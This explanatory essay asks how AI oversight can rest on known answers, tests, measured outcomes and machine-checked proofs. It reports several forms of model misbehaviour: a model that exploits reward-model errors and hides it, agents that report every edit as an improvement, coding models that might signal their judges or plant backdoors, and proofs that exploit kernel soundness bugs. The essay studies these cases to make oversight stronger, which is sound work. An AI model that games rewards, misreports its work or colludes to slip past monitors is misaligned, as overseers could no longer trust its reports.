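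*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores track human ones without choosing the items to label at random. It draws 20 candidate samples, and people label only the one where the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Across 15 datasets, this needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection. However, the method can't balance the sample for mistakes that all the models share, because those mistakes don't show up as disagreement.

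These savings are useful, but the number of labels stays at the same order of magnitude. Removing the need for labels altogether raises a more basic problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes it for judges that compare answers in pairs. Such judges often prefer longer, more elaborate answers. A natural remedy is to fit a statistical model that gives each answer a quality score, plus a bonus if it is elaborate, and then subtract the bonus.

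The verdicts alone can't determine the size of the bonus, however. Suppose the elaborate answers beat the plain ones by an average of one point. The judge may be giving a one-point bonus for elaboration, or the elaborate answers may really be one point better. Any mixture of the two explanations predicts the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Every size of bonus fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't narrow the range. The result of such a correction therefore depends on the analyst's assumption that elaboration and quality are unrelated. If that assumption is badly wrong, the correction removes credit for real quality.

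Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to apply the correction only if it improves agreement with a small set of trusted cases. With ten or more such cases, this check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 trials, although they can only bound its error rate at 6%. The second is to show the judge the same content in a plain version and an elaborate one. The two versions are equally good by construction, so any consistent preference between them must be bias, and each pair is a known-answer case that requires no judgement of quality. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time.

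A bias measured this way can also be bounded. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure how much a judge's scores move when irrelevant features such as formatting change, then compress the scores and add random noise. This guarantees that such a change will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. The guarantee covers only measurable biases on a fixed set of cases, and it concerns the judge's reliability, not its validity.

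### Known answers when nobody can judge the work

So far the known answers have come from engineers, but an engineer may not be able to tell whether a patch is good, particularly if the coding model is more skilled than the engineer. Using another AI model to supply the missing labels brings back the regress. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples used to test a judge. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so for those samples the test measures agreement between models.

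Hidden reference answers avoid this when the person setting the task knows something that the model doesn't. It is easy to multiply two large primes and hard to recover them from the product, so anyone can set a factoring problem they couldn't have solved themselves. Xu and colleagues built a simpler version by assembling answers from statements already known to be true or false, which fixed the quality of each answer in advance. However, tasks built to have known answers may not resemble the work that needs overseeing, and reference answers can themselves be wrong.

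Other questions have no known answer when the judge gives its verdict but get one later. A judge could predict whether a patch will cause a double charge within 90 days, and the company could score the prediction after 90 days without anyone needing to understand the patch. But the company learns the outcome only for patches it ships, so it never finds out how many rejected patches were good unless it runs some of them in a safe test environment. It also has to wait 90 days, during which an unreliable judge keeps approving patches.

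### Planting faults

The company can also create known answers by inserting faults. Software engineers have used this method, called fault seeding, since the 1970s. Suppose the company plants 50 faults in a large program and asks a judge to review it. The judge finds 40 of the planted faults, or 80%, along with 24 natural ones that nobody knew about. If it finds natural faults at the same rate, those 24 are 80% of the natural faults, so the program had about 30 and about 6 remain.

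Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. With 50 planted faults, the judge's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%, which puts the number of natural faults between 26 and 35. Planting more faults would narrow both ranges.

Planting faults wouldn't help if they were easier to find than the natural ones. If the judge finds only 40% of natural faults, the program had 60 of them and 36 remain, six times as many as the company thinks. This is a serious weakness, because people plant the faults they can think of. In the earlier example, every model wrongly believed that the payment provider discards duplicate charges. If the engineers believe it too, they will never plant a fault that depends on it, and the judge's detection rate won't measure how well it checks those patches.

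Planted faults also don't measure how often a judge flags good code. A judge that flagged every line would find all 50 planted faults, so the company needs some patches it knows to be good too.

### Auditing models with known flaws

Researchers have applied the same idea to whole models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden flaw, then tested whether auditors could find it. The flaw was a tendency to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents describing such errors, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to avoid admitting that it was doing so. The model also exploited other errors described in the documents, which it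 had not been trained to exploit.

Four teams who knew nothing about the flaw then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging for auditors inside AI companies, although four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. The training data also contained the invented documents, which gave the successful teams clues that a naturally arising flaw might not leave.

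Automating the auditor makes more trials possible. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that an AI auditor identified the hidden objective in 13% of single investigations, and 42% of the time when it combined findings from many investigations.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the exercise to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor found behaviours more easily when researchers had instilled them with invented documents rather than demonstrations. Training the models harder not to disclose these behaviours made the models more difficult to audit. An auditor's success rate therefore depends partly on how researchers planted the flaw, and nobody knows which method, if any, produces flaws as hard to find as natural ones.

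### Paying a monitor to look

These exercises measure how well a judge can detect faults when it tries. The economist David Rahman asked how to make sure that it does try. His *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) considers a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson, whose observations nobody else can see. Watching Friday takes effort. If Friday always works, Robinson can stop watching and just report that Friday worked. But once Robinson stops watching, Friday has no reason to work. Hiring a second monitor to watch Robinson would raise the same problem.

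In Rahman's solution, the employer occasionally tells Friday to shirk, secretly and at random. Robinson gets a bonus only if his report matches what the employer told Friday to do. The employer already knows the right answer, so doesn't need a second monitor to check Robinson.

In a simplified version, watching costs Robinson $10 and the employer arranges a violation 2% of the time. Robinson gets the bonus every time if he watches, and 98% of the time if he always reports "worked" without looking. Watching is worthwhile only if 2% of the bonus is at least $10, so the bonus must be at least $500. Halving the rate of arranged violations doubles the bonus required, and if the employer arranges none, no bonus is large enough. The employer can therefore get Friday to work almost all the time, but not all the time.

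The scheme depends on secrecy. If Friday can tell Robinson when he has been instructed to work, Robinson can report "worked" without looking and collect his bonus, while Friday shirks and still gets paid. An oversight chain faces the same danger if a coding model can signal to its judge, or if the judge can distinguish planted faults from natural ones. The scheme also assumes that the monitor responds to rewards. An AI judge has no wages, but training can similarly reward it for correct verdicts on planted cases.

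Even a perfectly motivated monitor needs to be able to recognise a violation. In Rahman's example, Robinson learns the truth whenever he looks. But a judge that wrongly believes the payment provider discards duplicate charges will approve a patch that relies on this, however carefully it inspects the code.

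## Can tests and measured outcomes anchor the chain?

Running a patch can expose a mistake that every judge shares. Suppose engineers connect the patched payment page to the provider's test system, cut the connection halfway through a payment and let the page try again. If the provider doesn't discard duplicates, its records will show two charges, even if every judge believes it does. But engineers often replace an outside service with a short program that imitates it, to make tests faster. Engineers who share the judges' false belief will write an imitation that discards duplicates, and the bad patch will pass.

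A test suite is a collection of such checks. Each test specifies an input and an expected result. The computer runs the program on that input, compares the output with the expected result, and reports a pass or a fail without anyone assessing the patch.

An outcome measure, such as the number of double charges after release, instead tracks what happens once the work is in use. Somebody still has to decide whether to believe the coding model's report that double charges have stopped, but the bank's records don't depend on that report.

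### Comparing a judge with a measured outcome

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested how much this matters. Park and Choi had an AI agent repeatedly edit a website's sign-up pages to get more visitors to sign up. An evaluator either accepted each edit, which then went live, or rejected it, which returned the site to the last accepted version. The researchers kept the agent, its tools and its task the same, and varied only the evaluator and the feedback that came with its decision.

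- Under self-report, the site kept any edit for which the agent gave a reason. The agent always claimed an improvement, so this meant accepting everything.
- The judge was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can reduce sign-ups.
- The outcome gate accepted an edit only if the number of sign-ups rose.

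The sign-ups came from a simulator. It calculated how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors would sign up, based on four features of the site: whether there was a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The simulator ran on a network the agent couldn't reach. Before every run, the researchers placed a secret string on the simulator's side and confirmed the agent couldn't retrieve it. The agent could therefore raise the count only by changing the site.

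The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. Each evaluator controlled three runs of six edits, making 54 edits in all. The agent claimed every edit was an improvement, but 56% failed to raise sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Accepted edits that were not improvements | Average sign-ups at the peak | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
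| Outcome gate | 0% (by definition) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one of the self-report runs, the first three edits to the site raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three followed conventional marketing advice, such as adding a quotation from a named customer. Sign-ups then fell to 91, but the agent recorded all six edits as improvements.

The judge was more critical, but it made mistakes in both directions. Its reported error rates correspond to accepting 4 of the 10 edits that didn't help and 5 of the 8 that did. With so few edits, the difference between those rates could easily be due to chance. The judge accepted a new banner with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23, and rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16. It could detect that a page had become longer, but it couldn't predict how strongly the simulated visitors would react.

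Park and Choi then gave the agent a task where success was visible in the files. The site had to meet five stated requirements, such as including an email field and having exactly three steps. On this task the judge accepted every edit that made progress and no others, so its error rate fell from 44% to 0. Self-report still accepted every edit, and half of them achieved nothing. The judge's failures on the first task seem to come from missing information, since the same model judged well when it could see what counted as success. The two tasks aren't fully comparable, because the bad edits the judge accepted on the first task did damage, while useless edits on the second left the score unchanged.

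With the outcome gate, the agent also saw how many sign-ups each edit had gained or lost, which might have helped it choose its next edit. To test this, Park and Choi ran a sign-only variant, in which the agent saw only whether the gate had accepted the edit. The site finished with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. The gate thus seems to help mainly by keeping bad edits off the site, although three runs of each variant are too few to rule out some benefit from the numbers.

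### How far the experiment generalises

The experiment is a pilot by two independent researchers, Park and Choi, with one agent and three runs per condition. They changed the definition of their main measure. Their draft preregistration counted an accepted edit as an error only if it had exactly zero effect. All three evaluators scored 0 by that definition, because the bad edits they accepted on the first task all reduced sign-ups. The new definition is more sensible, and Park and Choi report both results, but the experiment needs repeating under a plan fixed in advance.

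A more serious limitation is that the simulator's designers chose how much each feature mattered, so a judge who understood real visitors very well could still have done badly. Park and Choi reply that plausible ideas often fail with real people too. They cite reports from online experiments in which around two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible had no effect on the target measure or made it worse. That is a good reason to expect judges to make such mistakes on real websites, but it doesn't show how often they would make them.

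Park and Choi also describe the real website that prompted the study. Over about six weeks, an agent there approved its own work in all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This is one uncontrolled case, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to the simulator.

Real outcomes are also slower and noisier than simulated ones. Suppose 10% of visitors sign up and an edit would raise this to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to show each version to about 15,000 people. If it accepted any edit that was ahead without waiting for that many visitors, it would accept about half of the edits that made no difference.

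Even an exact count can measure the wrong thing. The agent once removed the email confirmation step for new users. Simulated sign-ups rose by 7, so the experiment recorded an improvement. The judge had rejected the edit, arguing that it would only add unverified sign-ups. The results list the rejection as a mistake, but a company that wants real customers would probably agree with the judge.

### Tests as samples of a specification

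Tests produce results sooner than outcomes do, but each test checks only one case. Suppose a payment can fail at any of 50 points, in any of 20 currencies and with any of 4 payment methods, and the customer may click one, two or three times. That makes 12,000 combinations. Forty tests cover 40 of them, and only a proof could cover them all.

The company can't use those 40 passes to put a limit on the fault rate, because the tests aren't a random sample. Engineers choose tests by thinking of things that might go wrong, so the tests leave out the cases nobody thought of. The company could instead replay 149 randomly chosen real payments. If none led to two charges, it would have the same 2% limit as for the 149 patches examined earlier. But 2% would be a terrible rate of double charging, and a rare combination probably wouldn't appear in the sample.

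Researchers have studied the gaps in test suites using SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The benchmark then runs hidden tests on the patch. Some of these failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, and others check that existing features still work. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each candidate.

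*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a bug from this set in Django, a framework for building websites. The fix changed a function that makes text safe to display, and the tests checked that function's output. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, needed a matching change. No test ran the second function, so a patch that left it unchanged passed.

For each patch that had passed all the SWE-bench Verified tests, an auditor in *SWE-Proof* (2026) tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. The paper reports that this succeeded for 26.8% of the patches. Some of those patches may be acceptable, because two good fixes can differ on a point that the bug report doesn't specify. *UTBoost* (2025) looked only at 26 problems in the benchmark whose tests it had found inadequate. Its stronger tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed,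 or 15.7%.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the relevant code from tests that run it but check too little. Software can find most of the first kind by recording which lines run. The second kind is harder to find because someone has to know what the correct result would be. *SWE-ABS* looks for these tests by generating plausible but wrong patches that pass them, then writes new tests to reject those patches. This applies fault seeding to the tests themselves and has the same weakness, since it finds only the gaps that the generated patches exploit.

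Tests may also miss much of what makes a patch worth having. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR cautions that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would. Still, a project needs code that other people can read and extend, which a test that only checks output can't measure.

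### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for a bug in Pylint, a code-checking tool, imported a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report didn't include that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

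The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult, so it overstates the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated.

A pass can mislead when a test checks for something the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. The pass was therefore evidence of what the model had seen in training rather than of its skill at fixing bugs.

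OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but it withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the instructions left out, while others let incomplete fixes pass. In one task reported by The Decoder, the instructions specified one space and the hidden test required two. The best models had still reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, broken tasks that those models passed must make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

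Mathematical problems have more definite answers, but writing down the right ones is still difficult. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard problems written by mathematicians. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, so a computer can score it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

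Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed similar. A flawed answer key may therefore be good enough for comparing models, as long as its errors affect them all about equally. But an oversight chain has to decide whether to accept a particular piece of work, so a wrong answer in the key can do harm every time that problem comes up.

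None of these failures required a model that had learned to satisfy tests without doing the task.

### Who found the errors

People and AI models found these errors, mostly by judgement. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in the SWE-bench Verified audit, and another team checked every flaw they reported. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them by reading the code and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and they classed 249 as broken. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

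Similarly, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems and that a full human review would follow. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes the corrected set as the result of that human review.

So these tests did need judges, but judging a test is more manageable than judging every patch, because one correction applies to all later patches. Running code can also settle some disagreements about a test. To overturn a patch, the auditor in *SWE-Proof* had to produce a test that distinguished it from the developers' fix, and anyone could then run that test. But deciding whether the Pylint tests were too strict still takes judgment, because it depends on what the bug report reasonably required.

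A review can still miss many flaws. Three engineers examined each SWE-bench Verified problem in 2024, yet at least 82 problems turned out to be flawed. The findings also depend on which problems are reviewed. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because a model often failed them. This works well for finding tests that reject correct work but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong work, because a bad patch that passes looks like a success. A company that investigates only failed patches will keep relaxing its strictest tests without fixing the gaps in the others.

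### Which questions have a test or a timely outcome

A company can use a test when someone can state the right result in advance, and an outcome measure when the outcome is known early enough to affect a decision. The payment company might ask these questions.

| Question | Available signal | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch prevent a double charge when the connection drops? | A test, within minutes | Whether something else causes double charges |
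| Do customers suffer fewer double charges? | The bank's records, over weeks | Whether there are faults too rare to have appeared |
| Can other engineers maintain the code? | Time spent on later changes, over years | How much of that time is due to this patch |
| Did the coding model introduce a fault on purpose? | No direct test or outcome | Almost everything |
| Will relying on the model leave engineers unable to find faults themselves? | Their performance without it, years later | Whether the company can still reverse the damage |

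Even with the bank's records, checking for rare faults takes a long time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is charged twice, the company needs about 30,000 payments without a double charge, and its customers bear the risk while those payments accumulate.

In some fields, only the easiest part of a question can be tested. Sarkar notes that machines can often check answers in mathematics and code, but that experts can reasonably disagree about how a financial regulation applies. A program can check whether a cited rule exists, but not whether the advice based on it is sound. Sarkar's system automatically blocked any answer that cited no rule. In two trials of eight tasks each, it blocked nothing because the model always cited a rule. Yet before any extra training, the model's score for citing rules that exist was only 0.50 in one trial and 0.38 in the other, a problem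 that a company tracking only blocked answers would have missed.

Intent is even harder to test, because the same faulty line of code could be an honest mistake or deliberate sabotage. Tests may catch the fault without showing which it was. They may also miss it, since a backdoor that opens only for one account number will pass any suite that doesn't include that number. The company could give the model opportunities to cheat and record what it does, but a model that recognised the set-up might behave differently elsewhere.

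Long-run harm eventually produces an outcome, but the company has to approve or reject the work long before then. It could use an early sign instead, such as complaints in the first month or how well engineers do on a short exercise without the model. Someone would then have to judge whether the early sign predicts the later harm, and the company couldn't check that judgement until it saw whether the harm happened.

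## Can machine-checked proofs anchor the chain?

Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover every case at once, and it can be trustworthy even when it is too long for anyone to read. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can skip the 13 million lines because a much smaller program checks every step. If that program works, its result is reliable even if the author was careless or dishonest.

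Machine-checked proofs reduce the need to trust the overseen system more than any other anchor does. We still have to trust the checking program, the machinery that runs it, and the statement of the theorem.

### How a small program checks a large proof

A proof assistant such as Lean has two parts. The first searches for the proof and may include a person, an AI model and automated procedures called tactics. It can be any size and need not be reliable. The second, the kernel, has a fixed list of rules of inference. It checks the finished proof by comparing symbols to see whether a rule permits each step, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

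OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* gives a three-line proof that an early model found. The theorem states that for every whole number n from 9 upwards, ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n! is a perfect square, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. When n is 9, for example, the expression equals 110 − 10, or 10².

1. The first line proposes n + 1 as the number to be squared. A claim that some number exists needs only one example, so the kernel lets the proof substitute n + 1 and go on to show that (n + 1)² equals the expression.
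2. The second line clears the division by n!. This is legitimate only if n! isn't zero, so the line cites a library theorem that says so. A person might leave that out, but the kernel would reject the step without it.
3. The third line does the algebra. The first factorial contains n! multiplied by (n + 2)(n + 1), and the second contains n! multiplied by (n + 1). The expression is therefore (n + 2)(n + 1) − (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)².

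The last two lines call tactics, which write out the algebra as many elementary steps for the kernel to check. A faulty tactic might write a wrong step, but the kernel would reject it. If the model had proposed n + 2 in the first line, the algebra in the third line would have failed.

### A weak checker and a strong prover

Someone needed an idea to propose n + 1, but confirming that it works took only routine algebra. Because checking a proof is easier than finding one, a simple program such as a kernel can check the work of a far more capable prover. Dorner and colleagues' limit on weaker judges doesn't apply to a kernel, because it checks proofs by fixed rules rather than by judgment.

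Checking a written proof still requires going through all of it. Interactive proofs avoid this by letting the checker question the prover. Suppose the payment page has 30 on-off settings, and a powerful model claims that none of the billion or so combinations causes a double charge. The company has a formula f that equals 1 for a faulty combination and 0 for a sound one, so the claim is that f sums to 0 over all combinations.

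Two settings, a and b, are enough to show the method. Suppose the fault occurs when a is on and b is off. Then f is a(1 − b), and the true total is 1.

- The checker asks for the subtotal over b as a formula in a. The honest answer is simply a, which gives 0 when a is 0 and 1 when a is 1, for a total of 1. A model that claims a total of 0 has to give some other formula, such as a constant 0.
- The checker picks a random number for a, say 7,341, although a real setting is only ever 0 or 1. The honest formula gives 7,341 and the false one gives 0. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula will almost certainly be wrong at a random point.
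- The checker fixes a at 7,341 and repeats the procedure for b. To stay consistent, the model has to give another false formula.
- With numbers chosen for both settings, the checker works out f once for itself and compares the result with the model's last answer.

With 30 settings, the checker needs 30 rounds instead of a billion calculations. The arithmetic wraps round at a large prime number p, as a clock's does at 12, and the chance that a false total survives is at most:

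number of settings × highest power of any setting in f / p

If the highest power is 10 and p is about two billion, that is 1 in 7 million, no matter how capable the model is. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the method in 1990. Shamir soon extended it to every question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take longer than the age of the universe.

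The guarantee holds only if the model doesn't know the random numbers before it answers and the question has an exact formula. The company can't write such a formula for whether a patch is easy to maintain.

### Who checks the kernel?

If a kernel accepts one contradiction, a prover can use it to derive any statement. Programmers call a flaw that allows this a soundness bug. The kernel therefore needs checking too, which seems to restart the regress one level down, but it is a single program used for every proof. Some designers keep it small enough to read. The core of HOL Light, another proof assistant, is about 400 lines long.

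Lean's kernel is larger. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel in a different programming language.

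The disproof was false. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains that it passed because of two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on certain nested data types. Nanoda made that check but failed to verify a name elsewhere. The only part of the disproof that the official kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel bug on 28 July, the day they received the report.

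Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The release notes for the August version, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five soundness bugs, including both of these, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for checking proofs from people you don't trust. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

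An honest author is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. The bug behind the Collatz disproof could be reached only by sending definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the mistake. This is less reassuring for AI oversight, where the author may be looking for bugs to exploit. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

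A second kernel helps against attacks, but it helps more against accidental errors. An accidental error would get past both kernels only if it fell in a gap they share. An attacker can look for one proof that exploits a different gap in each, as Kumar's did, although that is harder than exploiting one kernel. The kernels also need to be independent. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these data types was ported from the official code. AI judges also have shared blind spots, but a few lines of code can close a kernel's gap for good, and anyone can then recheck every old proof.

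Kernels can also be tested on known-answer cases. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests independent kernels, includes invalid proofs that every kernel must reject. One of them, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, supplies a false rule for reasoning about whole numbers. A checker that compares this rule with itself, instead of first working out the correct rule, accepts a contradiction. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, plans to let users recheck a whole project with several kernels using a single command.

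Another approach is to prove the kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports correctness proofs for parts of a Lean kernel, and the work exposed a soundness bug. Candle, a 2022 version of HOL Light, has a correctness proof that covers its machine code. But another proof assistant had to check that proof, so someone still has to trust that assistant.

A proof assistant can't complete this series by proving that its own logic is consistent. Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a machine can apply its rules. The argument starts from a sentence G that amounts to "this system doesn't prove G". If the system is consistent, it can't prove G. The system can carry out that reasoning, so it proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved "this system is consistent", it would prove G, which a consistent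 system can't do.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence in any case, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent. Logicians instead prove one system consistent inside a stronger one. In 2006, John Harrison added an axiom to HOL Light and used the extended system to prove the original consistent. Someone who doubts the weaker system has no reason to trust the stronger one, so the regress remains in principle. In practice, the logic has been the least troublesome part. According to de Moura, the bug behind the Collatz disproof was in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory.

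### The machinery underneath

Even a perfect kernel depends on a compiler, the program that translates its source code into instructions for the machine. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert malicious code. He altered a compiler in two ways. When it compiled the program that checks login passwords, it added a secret password of his own. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both alterations again. He could then delete the alterations from the source code, and each new version of the compiler would still contain them, though someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong.

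The same trick would work on a kernel. A corrupt compiler could recognise the kernel's source code and make the compiled kernel accept one chosen false statement. Engineers could read and understand every line of the kernel's source code without discovering the change.

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, which he described in full in 2009, is a partial answer. It applies when a compiler's developers claim to have used the compiler itself to build it from its published source code.

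1. Compile the source code with an unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler, which should behave exactly like the suspect one, although its machine code will look different.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, two programs with the same behaviour have compiled the same source code, so the results should be identical. Thompson's alterations would make the results differ, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same trick. The unrelated compiler can be slow or old, and nobody needs to certify it as safe. The method requires compilation to give the same output every time. It shows only that the machine code matches the source, so somebody still has to read the source and trust the processor.

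Ordinary mistakes below the kernel are a more common worry than sabotage. Lean offers a shortcut in which compiled code performs a long calculation and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, exploits a case where the compiled code doesn't match Lean's definition. By definition, a tiny slice taken from far beyond the end of a piece of text is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The firm used this to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from there it "proved" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor marked the result as valid, but listing the proof's assumptions would have shown that it relied on the shortcut.

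Code around a verified program can also fail. Bowne and Spindler (2026) discuss lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had proved correct. Claude tested it on more than 100 million unusual inputs and found two bugs, both outside the code that the proof covered. This result supports the proof, but bugs in the code it doesn't cover can still make the program fail for users.

### Proving the wrong statement

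A kernel establishes that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. It can't tell whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted.

Suppose the company wants a proof that no customer is overcharged. An engineer writes the specification as "the amount owed minus the amount charged is never below zero", and declares both amounts as natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero upwards. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. If a customer owes $10 and is charged $20, then 10 − 20 is 0, which satisfies the specification. The theorem is therefore true of any payment page, and the kernel will accept a proof that never mentions the patch.

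A proof's assumptions can also be false. To prove anything about duplicate charges, the company needs a formal description of the payment provider. If the engineers share the judges' false belief about duplicate charges, they will write it into the description, and the kernel will accept a proof that the bad patch is sound.

Such errors are common even in material that specialists use. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a standard benchmark of competition problems, each written in both ordinary language and Lean, and found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. It also measured how often AI systems could translate a problem into Lean and then prove it, counting only proofs that matched the original problem. The best success rate was about 36%. Earlier papers had reported 97% for translation and 69% for proving, which would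 give a combined rate of about 67% if both figures were accurate and independent. Correcting the benchmark raised the best rate to 70%, so the benchmark's errors account for much of the gap.

The translation can also differ from the human-readable argument. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the theorem is probably true. But mathematicians who studied the paper to learn why the theorem is true were reading an argument that the kernel hadn't checked.

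Comparator limits the problem by having someone the user trusts write the theorem's statement before the untrusted proof arrives. It then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. For Fermat's theorem, the reader has to check only one line of ordinary arithmetic. A theorem in a more abstract field may depend on pages of definitions, and a useful specification for a payment system would be longer still. If the company asks an AI model whether the specification says what the engineers meant, the chain again includes a judge. As with a test, though, one such judgement can cover many patches.

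### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release let mathematicians compare work that a kernel had checked with work that it had not. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long calculation, but a kernel would have rejected the argument if somebody had formalised it.

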